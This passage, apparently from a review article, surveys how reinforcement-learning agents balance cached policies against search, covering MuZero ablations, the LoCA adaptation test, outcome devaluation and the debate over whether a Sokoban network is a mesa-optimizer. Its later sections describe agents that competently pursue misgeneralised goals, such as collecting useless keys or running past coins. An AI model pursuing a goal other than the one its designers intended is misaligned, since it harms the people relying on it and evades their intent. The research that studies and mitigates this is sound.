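| Seaquest | 32,993 | 432,855 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,685 | 4,206 |
| Alien | 229 | 230 |
| Asterix | 238,993 | 85,254 |

Chung and colleagues ran most games only once, so the drop in Asterix could be due to chance. They found the clearest benefits in games with fast-moving objects, whose paths the model predicts well.

The agent's learned planning depends on its cached policy as much as MuZero's planning does. When Chung and colleagues removed the base policy and its values, the agent did not learn Sokoban at all, perhaps partly because it imagines at most five moves ahead.

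Thinker can't stop searching early when the answer is obvious, which Chung and colleagues list as a limitation. Wang removed this limitation by adding an action that ends the search and a small penalty for every search step. Wang tested the agent on a puzzle where it packs items of different weights and values into a bag. When the penalty rose from 0.0001 to 0.002, the agent cut its average search from 7.9 steps to 3.0. At all six penalties in the standard puzzle, it earned more reward than the best version with a fixed search length, after subtracting the search penalties.

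In two harder versions, which gave a bonus for a perfect solution, the agent that chose its own search length did worse than the best fixed length at the highest search penalty. With the larger bonus, it also did worse when search was free or nearly free. An agent that can choose its search length should always be able to match a fixed one, so this agent did worse because training failed to teach it when to stop, which is evidently hard even in a puzzle with nine items.

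### A model of human thinking times

People also think longer about some choices than others. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, asked whether an agent would show the same pattern if thinking used up time it could spend acting. They had 94 people play a game in 4×4 mazes whose edges wrapped around, with 20 seconds for each maze. Each time players reached the hidden goal, the game moved them to a random place, and they had to get back to the goal as often as they could.

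A recurrent network played the same game. At each step, it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of game time, or imagine a route of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. It generated the imagined moves using its own policy and learned model of the maze. The network then received the imagined route as an input, along with whether that route reached the goal. Imagining a route therefore saves time if it shortens the real route by more than 0.3 moves on average.

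After training, the network chose to imagine a route about 30% of the time. It collected fewer rewards when it was prevented from doing this, and also when it imagined the same number of routes at shuffled times, so it had learned when to plan as well as how. Although its weights were frozen throughout, an imagined route that reached the goal made the network more likely to take that route's first move, and one that failed made it less likely.

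Like the human players, the network imagined routes more often when it was far from the goal and at the start of a new route. It matched people much less closely on individual decisions. The correlation between people's thinking times and the network's probability of imagining a route was 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after accounting for distance to the goal. Distance alone predicted thinking times better, with a correlation of 0.27, although the model also explains why thinking time should vary.

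Jensen and colleagues also found that networks simulated fewer routes as training went on, and that smaller networks often simulated more than larger ones. Amortisation predicts both findings, and they match the trade-off between training and search in Hex.

### Choosing between the policy and the planner

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) made the choice between cached policy and planner explicit. Its agent had a fast policy, which had learned only part of the tasks, and a slow planner that worked everywhere. A third network chose between them. A move from the policy took 1 unit of time, and a plan of k moves took k + αk, where α is the planning time per move.

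The choosing network didn't see the environment directly, because it might then have failed in the same unfamiliar places as the policy. It saw the distance to the goal, its recent choices and a measure of the policy's uncertainty. The policy was really a group of networks, and in tasks with continuous actions the measure was how much they disagreed:

u(s) = Σⱼ Varᵢ[μᵢⱼ]

Labiosa and Hanna's agent reached its goals faster than agents that always planned or never did. When they let the policy keep learning from the planner, the agent gradually stopped calling the planner altogether.

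Language models can similarly learn when to plan. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) describes agents that learned when to write a plan, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning. These agents achieved more complex goals in the game Crafter. The paper also reports that planning at every step worsened performance on long tasks, and that never planning limited performance too.

The planner usually adjusts or starts from the policy rather than acting as a separate source of actions. Jensen and colleagues' model has one policy, which each imagined route adjusts. Muppidi and colleagues' agent plays from its policy while it searches, and the search starts from the same policy. Labiosa and Hanna's agent comes closest to switching between a policy and a separate planner, because its planner doesn't need the policy.

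In all these systems, however, the decision to plan is itself cached. Calculating the exact value of planning would require planning first, so a trained network estimates it quickly. The network learned where planning helped during training, so its estimates can be wrong when circumstances change. Disagreement between networks is a good sign that a place is unfamiliar, but if someone changed the reward at the end of a familiar corridor, all the networks might still select the old route.

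Designers also still make many of the choices:

| System | What the agent learns | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Which moves to search first | Simulations per move |
| DRC | When to delay | Ticks per step, penalty per step |
| Thinker | What to imagine | Imaginary steps per move, maximum depth |
| Dynamic Thinker | What to imagine and when to stop | Price of each search step |
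| Muppidi and colleagues' gate | How long to search | Available budgets, the planner, a perfect simulator |
| Jensen and colleagues' network | When to imagine a route | Time per move and per imagined route |
| Labiosa and Hanna's agent | When to plan, and how far ahead | The planner, available plan lengths, planning time |

The penalty for time spent searching matters most for interpreting how much an agent plans. Wang's agent searched less than half as long on the same puzzle when this penalty was 20 times as large. An agent may act mostly from its cached policy because that policy works well without planning, or because the agent was trained with a large penalty for planning time.

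## What the evidence says about deference to cached values

In the MuZero results, search adds little to most trained agents, which suggests, worryingly, that they rely mainly on what training stored. Such agents would defer to their cached values, meaning that they act on stored estimates without checking them by fresh computation. Some of those estimates are for things that are useful only as a means. A key earns no reward by itself, but training gives it a high stored value because it opens a chest that does. An agent that never rechecks this value might keep collecting keys as an end in themselves after they have stopped being useful.

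Some agents may well behave like this, but switching off their search can't show it.

### Why a small gain from search is ambiguous

Search may add little because the policy has learned to copy it and the two now agree. Their agreement in familiar conditions doesn't show whether they would still agree if conditions changed. After many trips, the delivery robot's policy and its search both choose left, so removing the search doesn't hurt performance. If someone then cuts the reward on the left and the model includes the change, search can still make the robot turn right.

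Search may also be unable to correct the policy, because it evaluates the leaves of its tree with the same network. The concern is stronger here, since one stale value would cause errors in both. But the policy and search will also agree when the value they share is correct, and the ablation score is the same in either case.

Planning may also add little because the task doesn't need it. If the best action is obvious from the current state, a small gain from planning doesn't show how the agent would behave on a task where it had to look ahead.

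A large gain from planning doesn't rule out deference to cached values either. Search greatly improves MuZero's play in Go, but that search relies entirely on stored values. If someone reversed the rules so that the player with less territory won, a MuZero with frozen weights would still use all 800 simulations to look for the best move under the old rules.

The ablations therefore measure how much search improves an agent's choices while the task stays the same. To test whether an agent still follows a stored value after the reason for it is gone, researchers have to remove that reason.

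### Devaluing the outcome

In an experiment called outcome devaluation, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food. They then make the food unappealing while the rat is away from the lever, for example by letting it eat its fill. When the lever returns, pressing it delivers no food, so the rat can't learn from pressing that the food is now worth less. It will press less only if it connects the lever with a food it no longer wants.

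*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) summarises the usual interpretation that goal-directed actions stop when the predicted outcome loses its value, while habits often continue, especially after very long training.

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed an influential explanation of habits as deference to cached values. They modelled the brain as two reinforcement learning systems, one that searches a model of the world and one that caches values. The system with the less uncertain estimates controls behaviour. Searching the model makes better use of limited experience, so that system tends to be in control early on, but long training makes the cached values reliable enough to take over.

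Whether habits depend on cached values is disputed. According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), newer accounts attribute habits to repetition, which can strengthen an action without storing any value for it. MuZero has both stored values and a policy head that stores only preferences between actions, and either could keep an outdated behaviour going.

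### The LoCA test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the idea for artificial agents. Their Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test uses an environment with two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides:

1. The agent trains everywhere. Reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now trains only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it can discover the drop but gets no new experience of anywhere else.
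3. The agent trains everywhere again, with the reward at T1 still at 1. At regular intervals, the researchers pause its learning, start it about halfway between the two points, and record how often it reaches T2 in time.

In the first environment, a small grid with γ = 0.97, an agent should head for the larger reward unless it is about 23 or more steps farther away than the smaller one. The local change at T1 therefore reverses the best route from almost every position.

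The agent's weights keep changing throughout, which makes LoCA gentler than changing a reward behind the back of a frozen agent. The agent has every opportunity to learn the news at T1. What matters is whether that news changes its behaviour in places it hasn't revisited. The score is

LoCA regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

where fᵢ is the share of runs that reach T2 at check i, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An ideal planner heads for T2 from the first check and scores 0. On the grid, the test separated the methods clearly:

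| Method | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| Learned model, full replanning at every step | 0.00 |
| Learned model, updates only the current state's value | 1.72 |
| Sarsa(λ), no model | 14.92 |
| Q-learning, no model | 39.52 |

The full replanner still scored 0 when the researchers made its model learn ten times more slowly, so the test doesn't merely reward fast learning.

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart must rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was coming to rest at the bottom. MuZero's regret ranged from 2.24 to 6.12 across six settings, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa(λ). It scored best with a moderate amount of random noise at the root of its search. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations made no substantial difference.

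MuZero made some use of what it had learned, but fell well short of ideal. The length of the task may be one reason. The cart needs 80 to 120 steps to reach either end point, and a search of 50 simulations can't go more than 50 steps deep, even if it never branches. From the starting positions, the search therefore had to rely on stored values for places the agent hadn't visited since the reward changed.

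Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from parts of the agent that depend on its past behaviour. They tested this with simple models that predicted the result of an action one, two or five steps later. Predicting further ahead helped an agent learn a new task, cutting its regret from 42.98 to 34.51. But it raised the LoCA regret from 1.68 to 34.77, because a five-step prediction depends on what the agent does in between, and the model had learned its predictions from the agent's old route.

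The MuZero result comes from one task and an independent implementation of the agent. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) point out that the size of the regret is also hard to interpret, because anything that speeds up ordinary learning in the third phase lowers it, whether or not it involves planning. In their view, MuZero failed the test, but its lead over Sarsa(λ) doesn't measure how much it plans.

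### Planners that fail

Wan and colleagues changed the test to pass or fail. They start the agent from all over the environment during the second phase, and it passes if its return gets close to the best possible.

Small differences in planning turned out to matter a great deal. Wan and colleagues compared three simple agents that learned the original task about equally well. One repeatedly picked a random state s and used its learned reward r̂ and transition probabilities p̂ to recompute the state's value:

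V(s) ← maxₐ [ r̂(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

This agent passed. A second agent applied the same update only to its current state and failed, because it couldn't leave the zone around T1 and so never updated the values elsewhere. A third updated random states but used a two-step model, and it also failed. The two agents that failed mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing, while Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collecting its reward of 1.

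Wan and colleagues think MuZero partly shares the second agent's problem, because it computes new value targets only for states it visits.

They also tested two deep agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated arm that had to reach one of two targets, and neither agent adapted. DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined experience, while PlaNet has no cached policy or value function and plans every action with its learned model.

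PlaNet's failure is important because it came from the model's outdated reward predictions and can't be due to a stale policy or value. Both agents train their models on a large store of past experience, and in the second phase that store still contained many visits to T1 from when its reward was 4. Emptying the store when the reward changed didn't help, because the model then learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

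Hamrick and colleagues describe fast adaptation to new situations as a common strength of decision-time planning. PlaNet's failure shows how much this strength depends on an up-to-date model, since an agent with an outdated one can replan at every step and still pursue a reward that no longer exists.

Changing the memory can solve this problem without changing the planner. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) had the agent discard old experiences only from the neighbourhood of each new one. With a large ordinary replay buffer, DreamerV2 still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 after the reward there dropped. This was more than the 2 available at T2, so even a perfect planner would have picked the wrong target. With local forgetting, the prediction for T1 fell to about 1, the model still predicted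 the reward at T2, and both DreamerV2 and PlaNet adapted.

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) got PlaNet and Dreamer to adapt by giving them separate models for different regions and updating only the model for the region where the reward had changed. Their agents divide the environment by reward, which suits a test with two reward sites but might work less well elsewhere. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' arm also needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. Neither group tested its method on MuZero, where accurate rewards might not be enough because the stored values would also have to change.

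### Does MuZero shift from search to habit?

Some researchers see MuZero as a dual-process system, with a fast, intuitive policy and a slow, deliberate search. Andrews, Garibbo and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncovering brain-wide planning strategies with deep RL* that MuZero shifts from search to learned policies over time, much as people do.

The search defers to the cached policy only in a loose sense. As the policy improves, the search departs from the policy's preferred move less often, but it still chooses every move. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's account, by contrast, the cached system takes over the choice of action.

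Andrews and colleagues trained MuZero on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, then randomized the weights of either its value network or its policy network. Without a trained policy, MuZero made over ten times as many errors on every class of problem, though it caught up with enough simulations. Without trained values, it did about as well as before on easy and moderate problems but made roughly ten times as many errors on the hardest ones. Stored values evidently matter most when the goal is too far for the search to reach. The results are preliminary, and random values differ from stale ones, which would steer the agent consistently in the wrong direction.

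For the link between habits and long training, Andrews and colleagues cite Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), whose *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* describes a different agent. It has a full policy π, which acts, and a simpler policy π₀, which works like a habit. Training maximises

E[R] − λ [ L(π₀) + L(π|π₀) ]

Here R is reward, L(π₀) measures how complex the habit π₀ is, L(π|π₀) measures how far the full policy π departs from it, and λ weights both penalties. The agent first earned rewards for one action, then received them whatever it did. The longer it had trained, the longer it kept repeating the action, as animals do. Removing π₀ weakened this effect.

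Grill and colleagues showed that MuZero's search has a similar built-in bias towards its policy prior. In the earlier two-action example, suppose long training has raised the prior for action A to 0.99, and then B becomes the better action. Even if every simulation returns the correct new value, the search won't try B until it has run about 1,800 simulations, far more than the usual 50. Like the original example, this leaves out root noise and rescaling, which would favour B. Further training could gradually lower the prior for A, but an agent with frozen weights would keep it, so its behaviour can stay outdated even when its value estimates are correct.

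### The Sokoban network's fixed ends

The DRC separates means from ends more clearly. It plans new routes for each level, but its preference for targets is cached in its weights and stays fixed.

If someone changed the scoring so that putting boxes on targets lost points, a frozen DRC would keep planning good routes to the targets. A person who could see only the board would make the same mistake. A fair revaluation test would need a visible sign of what each target is worth, such as its colour, and an agent that had learned to read such signs during training.

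Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the DRC as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 for learned systems that pursue goals by internal reasoning, and had no real examples at the time. Other researchers later argued that networks similar to language models solve small regression problems internally, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't count this as agentic behaviour.

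Their evidence is the network's mechanism for building routes, including the value-like activations along each route. This internal value lacks the step penalty in the training reward, a difference they consider harmless.

Whether the DRC counts as a mesa-optimizer depends partly on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues defined a mesa-optimizer as a system that searches through options using an objective it explicitly represents. In the DRC, the same activations serve as both the plan and its score, so there is no separate objective. Someone who considers the DRC a mesa-optimizer could reply that the activations do determine which route is chosen, and that it shouldn't matter where in the network the objective is.

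The missing step penalty is also weaker evidence of a distinct internal goal than it appears, because the network may have a goal that ignores route length or may just have learned a way to find short routes with little computation. Either explanation fits its choice of the longer route in the experiment with two unfinished routes. A better test would be to edit the signals that mark the targets and see whether the same machinery moves boxes to the new locations.

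Even if an agent is correctly labelled a mesa-optimizer, its goal isn't necessarily out of date. A network can pursue the intended goal or the wrong one whether or not it does internal optimisation.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's goal misgeneralises when the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They attribute an agent's low score to goal misgeneralisation if the pursuit of some reward explains its behaviour better than an arbitrary fixed policy does.

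One of their experiments comes very close to a means becoming an end. In a maze game called Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key:

chests opened ≤ min(keys collected, chests available)

During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key let the agent open another chest. Langosco and colleagues then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

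The agent's behaviour didn't adjust when the keys lost their usefulness. This supports the last step of the worrying inference, that something learned as a means can persist as an end. It wasn't strictly a revaluation test, because the reward for a chest hadn't changed. These agents also had no built-in planner, so the finding doesn't show how often means persist as ends in agents that search.

An agent acting on its cached policy isn't necessarily following its cached values. Langosco and colleagues examined this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Its value function had also misgeneralised, but in a different way from its policy. It gave the highest value to standing beside the end wall, and this value didn't clearly depend on whether a coin was visible.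 When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so its policy took it away from the place its value function rated highest.

More varied training makes such failures less likely. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

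Choosing training levels deliberately may help more. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs right may score nothing on that level but loses at most 0.1% of its average score, so ordinary training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, although they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

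Agents can also stay attracted to an old goal after training on a new one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one kind of object in a maze, then trained most of them to find another. When they later offered the agents pairs of objects, features of the first goal still attracted them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the second round of training strengthened the agents' attraction to that feature and left them less attracted to the new goal's other features.

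The old object was absent from the second round of these experiments, so the agents never had a chance to learn that it no longer brought any reward. Brown and Young's results show that new training doesn't automatically erase an old cached goal, but not that an agent would keep pursuing that goal after clear evidence that it had become worthless.

### When planning would help

Planning should help when an agent has the right goal but an outdated way of pursuing it. In Keys and Chests, a search with an accurate model could show that a surplus key brings no extra reward and that fetching it only delays reaching the last chest. But the search would have to reach the chest, because if it stopped at the key and relied on a stored value, it would repeat the policy's mistake of fetching the key.

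If an agent's goal is out of date, planning well makes things worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively and overcomes obstacles that would have stopped a less capable agent. This is why Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than incompetence. None of their experiments compares agents with and without a planner, so the effect of planning on these failures is still a prediction.

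Planning can also give an agent goals it cannot reach. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that generate target states and then plan how to reach them. Most of these agents treated every target they generated as reachable, even when it wasn't. Adding a component that learned to reject impossible targets significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.
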